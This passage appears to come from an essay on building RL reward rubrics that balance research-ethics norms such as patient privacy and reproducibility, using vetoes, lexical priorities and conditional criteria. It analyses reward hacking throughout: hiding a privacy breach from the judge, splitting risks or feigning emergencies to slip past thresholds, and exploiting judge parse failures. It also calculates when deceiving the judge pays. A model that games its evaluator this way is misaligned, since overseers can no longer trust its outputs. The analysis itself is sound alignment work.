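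Average costs can also hide how severe the harms are. Exposing one patient in each of 1,000 studies has the same average cost as exposing 1,000 patients in one study and none in the rest. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, aiming to make costs above any given threshold less likely. The resulting models were less harmful than ones trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. However, the training formula adds up the improvements over the reference model without subtracting the parts of the distribution where the new model is worse. A drop in minor harms could therefore hide a rise in severe ones, unless the developer gives severe harms extra weight.

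Other successors kept the limit on the average but enforced it differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier that changes during training with a fixed penalty.

Even an average limit works only if the judge measures the average correctly. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small vision-language model with GRPO under two limits of 10%, one on helping with harmful requests and one on refusing harmless ones. A scorer that overstates a rate lowers the effective limit by the same amount. Han's scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the effective limit was −6%, which no model can reach. The multiplier kept rising even though the model was actually refusing only about 2% of harmless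 requests. For privacy, understating the rate is more dangerous, because a judge that understates breaches by 4 points would turn a 10% limit into a 14% one.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation caused another failure. On a harmful request, the ordinary reward and the penalty both depended on the same harm score p, so the total was 1 − (1 + λ)p, where λ is the penalty multiplier. Raising λ increases the reward differences between answers, but the division cancels the increase. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model helped with 10.2% of new harmful requests, compared with 8.9% when it had no limit.

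Han fixed both problems by correcting the scorer with labelled examples and standardising each part of the reward before applying the multiplier. The rate of harmful help fell to 4.8%. In other runs with a calibrated scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on requests from outside the training set. Tighter limits reduced harm, but the rate still exceeded the 5% limit.

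### Vetoes in current rubric training

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a model on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The researchers studied how the model gamed its scores, for example by flattering the user, and added "defense rubrics" to penalise this. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper's method as an earlier one with a veto-style reward.

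Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion as essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. Their method, RLR3, computes

reward = m₁ × m₂ × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ)

The factor m₁ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A plan could therefore fall slightly short on either privacy or consent and keep most of its reward, but it would get nothing if it fell slightly short on both. The factor m₂ is 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

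Yu and colleagues trained an image-reading model on three datasets and compared RLR3 with a reward for correct final answers alone. RLR3 raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points. RLR3 also changes how the judge works and how scores are scaled, so these gains can't be credited to the veto.

In *V-Rubrics* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues apply a veto to "pitfalls", common mistakes such as describing something not in the image. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric. If the judge's verdict is missing or can't be parsed, the veto does not apply. This protects good answers from technical faults, but a model could exploit it by writing plans that the judge fails to process. For privacy, it would be safer to leave such plans out of the update. Adding the rubric raised the average benchmark score from 66.25 to 67.74, again without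 a separate test of the veto.

*CARE* provides that test. During training, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the model seems to be exploiting a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a "resist" criterion that forbids the trick. For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the model wrote Python code, which satisfied the criterion that the output be "a script". The new criterion ruled out programming scripts. Failing any resist criterion sets the reward to zero:

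reward = (share of all criteria met) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

where each s is 1 if the answer meets that resist criterion and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on three tests of general instruction-following, where higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Resist criteria averaged with the others | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
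| Resist criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Resist criteria as vetoes, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto beat averaging on all three tests, which suggests that the model had been making up for its tricks by scoring well on other criteria. But a veto is risky when the judge is unreliable, as the last row shows. The judge was much worse at recognising tricks without reference answers. Other leading models agreed with 65.3% of its decisions without them and 95.2% with them. The resulting model did worse on two of the three tests than one trained on the fixed rubric. Li and colleagues warn that a veto also amplifies the effect of a badly specified constraint.

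### What the judge's mistakes cost

A false alarm lowers a plan's average reward much more under a veto than under a weighted sum. Suppose the judge wrongly flags Plan B 30% of the time, perhaps because it reacts to the patient records and doesn't account for the secure environment. Plan B then scores 0.70 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.49. Plan C has no records to flag and still scores 0.55, so training favours Plan C, even though it contains no study. Plan B averages more than Plan C only if the false-alarm rate is below about 21%. Under the weighted sum, Plan B would lose only its 5 privacy points with each false alarm, and it would average 0.625.

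The developer could run the judge five times and take the majority verdict. If the mistakes were independent, this would cut false alarms from 30% to about 16% and put Plan B ahead again. But a judge that lacks the background to assess secure environments will probably make the same mistake every time.

Suppose the judge never wrongly flags Plan B, but the model rewrites Plan A to hide the fact that the records will be public. If the new wording is vague, the judge may find no breach but also no proof that the patients are protected. The plan then avoids a veto but earns no privacy points, so it scores 0.75. Hiding the breach scores higher on average than Plan B only if the judge catches it less than about 7% of the time.

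A plan that hides the breach scores higher if it also convinces the judge that the patients are protected, because the judge then awards the 5 privacy points too, for a total of 1.00. Hiding the breach then has a higher expected score than the best honest plan whenever the judge catches it less than 30% of the time. If the false alarm rate on Plan B is also 30%, the best honest choice is Plan C at 0.55, and hiding the breach has the higher expected score at any detection rate below 45%.

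Yu and colleagues found that their judge was right about 95.0% of criteria on ordinary answers, but on answers written to fool it, it credited 18.0% of the criteria it should have refused. A privacy judge with that error rate would catch 82% of hidden breaches, enough that lying would not increase the average reward in the hospital study. The error rate may rise during training, because training reinforces whatever wording gets past the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues call it "verifier failure" when the judge used in training credits criteria that a panel of leading models rejects.

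A judge may also be too lenient for a veto ever to apply. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the problems in their papers. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. On a scale from 1 to 9, the scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but AI judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33. With such judges, a veto on plans that scored 3 or less would hardly ever apply.

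The survey covers novelty, feasibility and the probability that a hypothesis is true, which are questions of scientific merit rather than ethics, and a judge that answers a yes-or-no question about a privacy breach may behave differently. Judges can also be too strict, as the AI jury in Goel and colleagues' study was. A developer therefore has to measure both kinds of error on the critical criterion, using some plans with known breaches and some without. Training a specialised judge may help, since a model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences outperformed leading general-purpose judges by up to 27%.

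### Where a veto gives the model nothing to learn from

Publishing one patient's record and publishing everyone's both score 0 under a veto. Once a plan contains a breach, the model gets no extra reward for keeping the breach small. A developer can fix this by giving forbidden plans negative rewards in proportion to the harm, such as −0.1 for exposing a tenth of the patients and −1 for exposing all of them. Every forbidden plan would still rank below every permitted one.

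Graded penalties also help when a whole group of plans breaks the rule. If one plan in twenty protects the patients, only about 34% of groups of eight will contain a permitted plan. In the other groups, a veto sets every reward to 0, so the model learns nothing from them, even about statistical power. With graded penalties, it would at least learn to expose fewer people.

If exactly one plan in a group of eight is not vetoed, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 whatever its score, because the standard deviation is proportional to the only nonzero reward. Plan C, scoring 0.55, would get the same advantage as Plan B, scoring 0.70. A plan with no study is much easier to write than one with a secure environment, so a model that starts out breaking the rule may learn to write plans like Plan C before it ever writes one like Plan B.

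Choosing training tasks carefully can reduce the number of wasted groups. Han tried 598 candidate requests on the untrained model, sampling four answers to each, and kept the 130 for which some answers were harmful and some were not. But this excludes requests the model always answers harmfully, where it most needs to improve.

Two vetoes can leave no permitted plan. If reproducibility also had a veto, Plans B and C would fail it and Plan A would still fail privacy, so all three would score 0. Exposing every patient would then score the same as exposing nobody. More vetoes also mean more false alarms. With ten vetoes that each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a faultless plan would lose its whole reward about 40% of the time.

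A criterion's wording matters more under a veto than under any other rule. If the criterion forbids "publishing patients' records", the model could still publish a table of birth months and operation dates, which would identify many patients without containing a full record. If it forbids releasing "anything derived from patient data", it rules out Plan B, whose published results come from that data. A ban on any risk of exposure would leave only Plan C, since data leaked even from UK Biobank's secure platform.

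A measurable boundary is better, such as requiring at least ten people to share any published combination of attributes. But a plan with ten people in its smallest group could keep its score of 0.70 while an otherwise identical plan with nine would receive no reward, so the model will tend to write plans that only just pass.

### Rights and catastrophic stakes

The moral argument for a veto is that some acts wrong a person in a way that benefits to other people can't make up for. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. If a hospital publishes a patient's diagnosis, other scientists can check the study, but the patient bears the loss. Adding the gain and the loss together treats the patient as a means to somebody else's benefit. The Belmont commission's one absolute rule, against brutal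 or inhumane treatment, is a constraint of this kind.

A limit on average violations does not treat rights as side constraints. Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which one should minimise the total number of violations, even by violating one person's rights to prevent five similar violations. A 10% privacy limit likewise treats breaches as a quantity to keep low.

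Critics such as Samuel Scheffler find side constraints puzzling. If violations are so bad, why is it wrong to commit one to prevent five? Defenders answer that a right is a claim each person has against being treated in a certain way, not a claim that such treatment should be rare.

The harder objection is that an absolute veto applies even in a catastrophe. Suppose a deadly epidemic begins, and publishing the hospital's records would help scientists find a treatment sooner and save 100,000 lives. The veto gives this plan 0, the same as Plan A, which exposes the patients so that a few scientists can rerun an analysis. Few people would accept that the two plans are equally wrong.

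The usual reply is threshold deontology, the view that a constraint applies until respecting it would cause extreme harm, and that beyond this point consequences determine what is right. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is among its defenders, and Nozick left open whether avoiding a catastrophe could justify violating a right. A threshold differs from a heavy weight because the benefits of breaking the constraint don't count at all below the threshold. In a reward, the gate would be 0 for a plan that breaches privacy unless the plan is expected to save at least T lives.

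Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that any value of T is arbitrary. If T is 1,000, the breach is forbidden when it would save 999 people but allowed when it would save 1,000, and one extra life hardly seems enough to make a serious wrong permissible. Defenders can reply that many reasonable rules have vague boundaries and that anyone applying one must draw the line somewhere.

In training, the bigger problem is who estimates the lives saved. If a claimed emergency lifts the veto, a model could regain Plan A's 0.75 by describing every study as urgent, and a judge as lenient as those in Bao and colleagues' survey might believe it. Real emergencies on this scale are so rare that a model hardly needs training on them. A developer can therefore keep the veto absolute during training and leave exceptions to people.

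Catastrophic stakes can also be a reason for a veto. In pathogen research, the forbidden act may itself cause the catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved could still want a rule that no estimated benefits can override, because the estimates are so uncertain.

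## Strict priority orderings

A strict priority ordering, or lexical order, ranks the norms and compares plans the way a dictionary orders words. The plan that does better on the first norm wins, and the second norm counts only if the plans tie on the first.

Suppose a developer ranks the hospital norms in this order: privacy, reproducibility, fair selection, statistical power. Plan A comes last because it exposes the patients. Plans B and C tie on privacy and both fail reproducibility, so fair selection decides between them. Plan B wins because it selects patients fairly, while Plan C selects nobody. A privacy veto puts the three plans in the same order.

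The two rules give different results when privacy is a matter of degree. Suppose a veto requires that at least ten people share any published combination of attributes. A plan whose smallest group has 10 people and one whose smallest group has 1,000 both pass, so the choice between them depends on the other criteria. A ranking still puts the plan with 1,000 first, even if its data are too coarse to answer the research question. When two plans both fall below the threshold, a simple veto rejects both, but a ranking still places exposing one patient above exposing everyone.

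### Rawls and the Declaration of Helsinki

The philosopher John Rawls made the idea of a lexical order, which he also called a serial order, well known in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle, which gives everyone the same basic liberties, comes before his principle about social and economic inequality, so a government may not restrict some people's freedom of speech to make everyone richer. Rawls doubted that lexical orders are correct in general. He warned that later principles never come into play unless the earlier ones make definite demands that people can fully meet. Equal liberty might meet this condition, but maximising happiness would not, because there is always more happiness to pursue.

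The World Medical Association (WMA) kept a rule of this kind when it revised the Declaration of Helsinki in 2024, which says that the purposes of medical research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". The WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) reports that some commenters wanted to soften or remove this sentence and others wanted to strengthen it. The drafting group kept its substance because of the abuses that had led to the Declaration. It also added a paragraph saying that the principles still apply in public health emergencies.

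The rule seems closer to a ban on violating participants' rights than to an instruction to minimise every risk they face. Read literally as a lexical order, it would forbid any study that put participants at slight risk for other people's benefit. But the Declaration permits research whose importance outweighs the risks and burdens to participants, and the drafting group accepted that people sometimes freely join trials that mainly help others.

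### When one number can express a ranking

With yes-or-no criteria, a weighted sum enforces a strict ranking of the criteria if each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights. The hospital rubric's six boilerplate criteria total 6 points, so statistical power must weigh at least 7, fair selection 14, reproducibility 28 and privacy 56. As fractions of the 111-point total, Plan B then scores 0.72, Plan C 0.56 and Plan A 0.50. A developer who wants strict priority only for privacy, with the other criteria simply added up, can keep the original weights and raise privacy to 16.

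Graded scores need much larger weights. If the judge scores privacy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, a single step must outweigh the other 15 points, so privacy needs a weight above 15,000.

If the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no reward can express the ranking at all. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954. Suppose some reward did express it for plans with a privacy score x and a reproducibility score y:

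1. For every x, a plan with y = 1 must get a higher reward than a plan with y = 0, so there is a gap between the two rewards.
2. A plan with a higher x beats every plan with a lower x, so the gaps for different values of x never overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Each x therefore has a fraction of its own.
4. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but not all the values of x between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions, so no such reward exists.

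Computers store only finitely many values, so this is not a practical barrier. GRPO also compares only a few plans at a time. A developer could sort the eight plans in a group lexically and reward them by their position. This would express the ranking exactly, but the rewards would not reflect the size of the differences between plans. Exposing one extra patient could lower a plan by as many places as exposing everyone.

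### What a dominant weight does to learning

Suppose half the plans in a group protect the patients. If privacy is worth 16 points, the standard deviation of the group's points is about 8, so the 3 points for statistical power raise a plan's advantage by about 0.4. If privacy is worth 15,000 points, the standard deviation is about 7,500, and the same 3 points raise the advantage by 0.0004. The model then learns almost nothing about the other norms until all the plans in a group tie on privacy.

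A ranking is meant to do roughly that, but the judge's mistakes can break the ties. If all eight plans protect the patients and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about a third of the groups will contain at least one false alarm. In a group with exactly one, the flagged plan gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each, almost regardless of how good they are.

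### Training on several rewards in order

A developer can instead keep the norms separate during training. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the learning algorithm several rewards ranked by importance. The algorithm looks for behaviour that maximises the first reward and, among the behaviours that do, chooses one that earns the most of the second.

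Some of their algorithms estimate how much of each reward an action will eventually bring. They keep the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on the first reward, then compare those actions on the second. Others adjust the model directly, improving its performance on the second reward while using a multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, to keep its performance on the first from falling. Unlike Safe RLHF, this method doesn't need a limit on violations, which is useful when nobody knows how safe a system can be.

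Skalse and colleagues prove that the first kind of algorithm finds the right behaviour under certain conditions. The proof requires finitely many situations and actions, an algorithm that keeps trying every action in every situation, and a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. Developers usually can't know that difference in advance. With a larger tolerance τ, the final shortfall on each of the top two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall could be as large as 1. These guarantees apply only to the finished model, so it may still cause harm while learning.

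They tested the algorithms on simple control problems with safety costs. In one, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 10% chance at each step of being pushed in a random direction. One lexicographic algorithm was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. The pushes make any route near an unsafe square risky, so presumably the algorithm learned to stay away from the goal, which is the grid's equivalent of Plan C. Two other lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as most of their rivals and earned the most reward.

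In another test, a car had to cross a busy junction. None of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions better than a car acting at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" when the first objective is too hard. This would be alarming for research norms, because a model that couldn't learn to protect patients would still learn to run well-designed studies that expose them to harm.

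### Thresholds and alternation

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies rankings in which every norm except the last has a threshold, and scores above the threshold count as equal to it. If privacy ranks first and its threshold is a smallest group of ten people, plans with smallest groups of 10 and 1,000 tie on privacy, and the next norm decides between them. Below the threshold, the plan with more privacy is preferred regardless of how the plans score on the other norms.

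They found that thresholded Q-learning, an established algorithm for such problems, can fail even in a small maze. The agent's first objective was to reach a goal, and its second was to avoid bad squares on the way. Because the algorithm discounts future rewards, only the final step into the goal could meet the threshold. At every earlier step, the agent pursued only the first objective and ignored the bad squares. Without discounting, every action seemed to meet the threshold, so the agent had no reason to reach the goal. Rubric training usually gives one undiscounted reward to a whole plan, so it should avoid this particular fault.

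Their own method finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold and computes a change to the model that would improve it. If that change would harm a more important objective, the method adjusts the change's direction, or stops if no safe direction exists. On the maze that thresholded Q-learning had failed to solve, 4 of 10 training runs produced an agent that succeeded 90% of the time. On a second maze, where avoiding bad squares was the top priority, 7 of 10 did. The method can therefore work where the older one fails, but it is unreliable even for a tiny network in a maze.

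In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (March 2026), Lan, Xiong and colleagues sorted HealthBench's criteria into five groups, such as accuracy and completeness, and trained language models on one group at a time, switching between groups during training. Models of four sizes scored between 0.011 and 0.026 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on a weighted sum. The largest model scored 0.788 instead of 0.762.

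Lan and colleagues suggest that adding the groups together weakens the signal by making rewards less varied. The average variance was 0.10 for the combined reward and between 0.16 and 0.20 for single groups. Lower variance can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so lower variance doesn't in itself make updates smaller.

The order in which the model was trained on the groups affected the results, but it didn't set their priority, because the method doesn't protect what the model learned in earlier stages. If a developer trained a model on privacy first and openness last, the last stage would reward publishing patients' records, and the model could unlearn the privacy norm. Medical criteria seldom conflict in this way, so the results don't show how serious the problem would be for research norms.

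### The problem of risk

Even a perfectly trained ranking has trouble with uncertainty. Suppose Plan B's secure environment has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the records, while Plan C, which uses no records, has no chance of a leak. The argument then runs:

1. Protecting patients' privacy takes priority over any amount of scientific knowledge.
2. If so, any reduction in the chance of a breach also takes priority over any amount of knowledge.
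3. Plan C has a lower chance of a breach than Plan B.
4. Therefore Plan C is better than Plan B, whatever Plan B would discover.

If avoiding risk takes strict priority, a study that could lead to a cure for a disease would still rank below any less risky option. Nearly every useful study involves some risk, so doing nothing would nearly always rank first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this way of ranking options "implausibly fanatical".

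Someone who accepts premise 1 can reject premise 2, but then has to say how the priority works when a breach is only possible. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three answers. The first is to tolerate no risk, which leads back to Plan C. The second is to apply the priority only to breaches that are certain to happen, which makes it useless because almost nothing is certain. Even under Plan A, which publishes the records, it is possible that nobody will look at them. The third is to set a threshold, such as a 1% chance of a breach, above which no discovery can justify the risk.

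*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a problem for applying an absolute prohibition only when the probability of violating it exceeds a threshold. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and each group can be saved only by shooting the skier responsible. Shooting a skier is right if he is doing this deliberately but absolutely forbidden if he is unaware of the danger. The probability that each skier is innocent may be just below the threshold, while the probability that at least one is innocent is above it. It then seems permissible to shoot each skier but forbidden to shoot both.

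The same thing happens with research. Two studies that each have a 0.9% chance of a breach pass a 1% threshold separately, but together they have a chance of about 1.8% and fail. A model in training could exploit this by splitting one risky study into two. The developer could apply the threshold to everything the model does, but if the model writes 10,000 plans, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. To stay below 1% in total, the model would have to stop after about 100 plans. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal courts, which would have to stop convicting people under such a threshold because over millions of trials they are almost certain to punish someone innocent.

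Some philosophers apply the threshold separately to each person at risk. Risks to different patients are then not added together, but the rule gives strange results when chance selects the victims. With a limit of 1% per patient, it would forbid a plan with a 1.1% chance of exposing one particular patient but allow publishing the records of a random 0.9% of 500,000 patients, which is certain to expose 4,500 people. Huemer's own example is a soldier who may not take a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person but may destroy one of ten cities at random.

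### Ignoring tiny risks or capping the benefits

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) uses decision theory to defend lexical priorities. It proposes leaving very unlikely outcomes out of the calculation. If a one-in-a-thousand chance is small enough to ignore, Plans B and C tie on privacy, and Plan B wins on its other merits.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Suppose it is acceptable to ignore chances below one in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular pill is one in 10 million, so if each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is ignored, whether the pill is poisoned or a painkiller.

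A model could do the same with a risk assessment by dividing a one in 1,000 chance of a leak into twenty possible causes, such as a notebook, a results file or a stolen laptop, each with a chance of one in 20,000. If the judge ignores any chance below one in 10,000, it will ignore the whole risk.

Lee-Stronach suggests comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely one, so that at least one outcome always counts. Smith replies that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the answer. He proposes ignoring outcomes only if they would be abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. A patient's record left in a notebook needs little explanation, so the judge would have to count it however finely the plan divided the risk. But this rule also means that no risk in a pure lottery can be ignored, however small. A single poisoned pill among 10 million would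 count, because drawing it would be no more abnormal than drawing any other.

Another reply is to keep ordinary numbers but cap the value of the lower norms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is worth at most 100 points in total, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify an action with up to a 10% risk of doing so.

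The hospital rubric already works like this when privacy has a weight of 16, because the other criteria can never add up to more than 15. If someone scored the study after it was finished, Plan B would earn 3 points more than Plan C without a leak, so it would do better on average as long as the chance of a leak was below about 19%. The other criteria could justify at most a 94% risk of a leak. To lower that maximum to 1%, privacy would need a weight of 1,500, which would make the other norms negligible whenever plans differed on privacy.

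The cap also has a moral drawback, because beyond some point saving more people adds almost no value. A cure for a million patients might count for little more than a cure for a thousand. Huemer would give up the strict priority and let a large enough benefit outweigh any violation. The weight of a possible violation is then its probability multiplied by the weight of a certain one.

### How a model can exploit a ranking

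Under a ranking, a model can gain a lot by making a lower norm look like part of a higher one. For example, a plan that withholds its code "for privacy", in case it contains a patient's ID number, could beat one that checks the code and publishes it. The reward would then favour studies that nobody can verify. A narrow privacy criterion helps, such as one that counts only what an outsider could learn about a patient from the published files.

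Errors in the score for the top-priority norm can also decide the ranking. Suppose privacy comes first, Plan P is more private than Plan Q by 0.01, and the judge's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The judge will put Q ahead about 36% of the time, and in those cases P will lose however much better it is on every other norm. Graded scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower-priority norms rarely count, and the model learns whatever wording adds a hundredth of a point to its privacy score.

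The developer could treat scores within 0.05 of each other as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose three plans score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 for privacy, and the less private ones are more useful. The first beats the second because they tie on privacy and it is more useful, and the second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first on privacy. No set of rewards can express a circular ranking. Measuring every plan's distance from the best one, as Skalse and colleagues do, avoids the problem. In this example, the first plan would be eliminated and the second would win.

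A model can also neglect every norm below the top one. If the top norm is to prevent leaks, the model can keep gaining reward by adding safeguards to an empty study, because it can nearly always make a leak slightly less likely. Rawls warned of this problem with first principles that nobody can fully satisfy. A threshold on the top norm solves the problem, provided the model can reach it.

### Whether one ranking fits every conflict

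The most natural order for the norms discussed so far is biosecurity, privacy, fairness, then openness, since a pandemic would be the worst outcome and secrecy is often the easiest to tolerate. This order rules out Plan A and requires withholding a dangerous method. Applied strictly, though, it would stop nearly all research on infectious diseases, including the suspended tuberculosis projects, because almost all of it carries some tiny risk of misuse.

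Ranking privacy strictly above fairness also works badly. People from small groups are the easiest to re-identify, so the system would often leave them out of the data, and doctors would then know least about the patients whom researchers already neglect. If fairness came first, the system would publish identifiable records whenever doing so made the sample even slightly more representative.

Openness can't always come last either, since even Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data during a major outbreak. In the H5N1 dispute, both sides appealed to public safety, so ranking safety first would not have settled it.

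Strict rankings work better when the higher norms are thresholds to meet rather than quantities to maximize. MacKay and Saylor's ranking for fair selection starts with the rule that nobody may face an unacceptably high risk. A rule requiring the lowest possible risk would have excluded most trials. A developer could likewise set thresholds for biosecurity, privacy and fairness, and then maximize openness within them. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the order of the thresholds makes no difference if a single solution can meet them all.

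The order affects which plan is best when no plan can meet every threshold, as in the blood pressure study, whose budget was too small to meet both the power and fairness thresholds. If power comes first, the best plan has a standard error of about 0.12 for group 2 instead of the required 0.1. If fairness comes first, the best plan recruits 600 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2, and the chance of detecting the effect falls from the required 80% to about 75%. Each plan narrowly misses one threshold, so it matters little which norm the developer puts first. But with yes-or-no criteria, that near miss would count as a complete failure.

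## Conditional criteria and referral to human reviewers

When weighing, forbidding or ranking, a developer keeps the norms as they are and decides which one gives way. The developer can also rewrite the norms so a single plan can satisfy them all. For cases the wording doesn't cover, the developer can train the system to stop and ask a person.

### Richardson's account of specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed this kind of rewriting in 1990 and called it specification, which means adding clauses to a norm that state what, when, how, by whom or to whom something is to be done. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) sets out Richardson's conditions. Anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one. The added clauses must have real content, not just create an exception, and they must be relevant to the old norm.

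These conditions exclude some plausible rules. Beauchamp and Childress specified respect for autonomy as following a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) points out that patients sometimes change their minds without updating the directive. A doctor who then follows the directive obeys the rule without respecting the patient's autonomy.

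*Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation* (van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues, 2018) retells Richardson's example. The parents of a severely malformed newborn want doctors to let the child die by withholding food and fluids. Three norms seem to conflict: not killing innocent people, respecting parents' reasonable choices, and acting in the patient's best interest. The people deciding ask why killing is wrong, and conclude that persons deserve respect because they are self-conscious. They therefore narrow the first norm to people who are self-conscious or could become so. If the medical evidence shows that this child could almost certainly never become self-conscious, the norm no longer forbids what the parents want. If the child could, they instead narrow the second norm to choices that respect the child's rights, and the doctors may overrule the parents.

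Richardson describes the method used in this example as "qualitatively tailoring our norms to cases", in a passage quoted by Wang (2025) in *On value compatibility*. The method gives the norms no weights, and it differs from a strict ranking because the facts of the case determine which norm changes. The result is a new norm for all similar cases, so a developer can write it into a rubric before training begins.

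### Does the new wording hide a weighing?

Critics reply that the weighing still happens but is hidden. Beauchamp has proposed a rule that doctors must respect parents' refusal of treatment unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates the child's rights. The rule gives a clear answer when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion their child needs. But according to *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, such rules conceal the considerations behind them, including how severe the harm is and how likely treatment is to work. Robert Veatch similarly argues that specification seems to imply a ranking of principles within a limited domain.

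Richardson answers this kind of objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. He argues that people can choose rationally between conflicting considerations without a common scale or a higher principle. They can adjust their general principles to fit their judgements about cases, and vice versa, until the whole set is coherent. The original considerations are then "not so much compared as transformed". In the newborn case, the narrower norm is justified if it explains why killing is wrong in other cases and fits the other commitments of the people deciding.

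This reply shows that a specification can be based on something other than weights, but coherence may not be enough to choose between specifications. Van der Wilt and colleagues apply the method to trials of new blood thinners, which enrolled mostly men and patients in their early seventies. Premenopausal women may bleed more on these drugs, so a norm that trials should benefit participants more than harm them seems to exclude these women. Van der Wilt and colleagues suggest limiting the norm to participants "who are not altruistically motivated". That removes the conflict, but it would also let altruists join a trial that was almost certain to injure them, so someone still has to decide how much risk altruism can justify.

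A developer can at least keep the reasons for a condition visible. *Systematic and transparent inclusion of ethical issues and recommendations* describes a clinical guideline that allowed staff to restrain patients who could no longer make informed decisions, if this was in their best interest. The reviewers added the condition that staff must have no feasible way to get consent from someone such as a relative. They recorded the new clause and its justification beside the recommendation, so a later reader could challenge either.

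### Turning the European rule into criteria

"As open as possible, as closed as necessary" leaves open what makes closure necessary, so almost any plan can claim to comply. A developer could replace it with three conditional criteria:

1. If the study uses no data about individual participants, the plan publishes its data and code.
2. If the study does use such data, the plan publishes its code and gives vetted researchers managed access to the data.
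3. If managed access is impossible, the plan publishes its code and gives a reason that someone can check.

Under Richardson's conditions, the third criterion is a specification of a norm broader than reproducibility, that others should be able to check as much of the work as possible. It is not a specification of reproducibility itself, because a plan can satisfy the criterion even when no outsider can rerun the analysis.

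Applying the criteria also requires some weighing. If a secure environment would take half the study's budget, somebody has to decide whether managed access is impossible or just expensive. The developer should set a cost limit or name the person who decides.

Suppose these criteria replace reproducibility in the hospital rubric, with the same 3 points for whichever one applies. Plan A fails the second criterion because it gives everyone the records, so its score falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If the hospital really can't admit outsiders, and Plan B explains why and publishes its code, its score rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Plan B, the right plan, then scores higher without any change in the weights.

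But Plan C has no patient data, so the first criterion applies. A judge reading the criterion literally might give Plan C 3 points for openness because it has no data or code to withhold. Plan C would then score 0.70, even though the study doesn't exist.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

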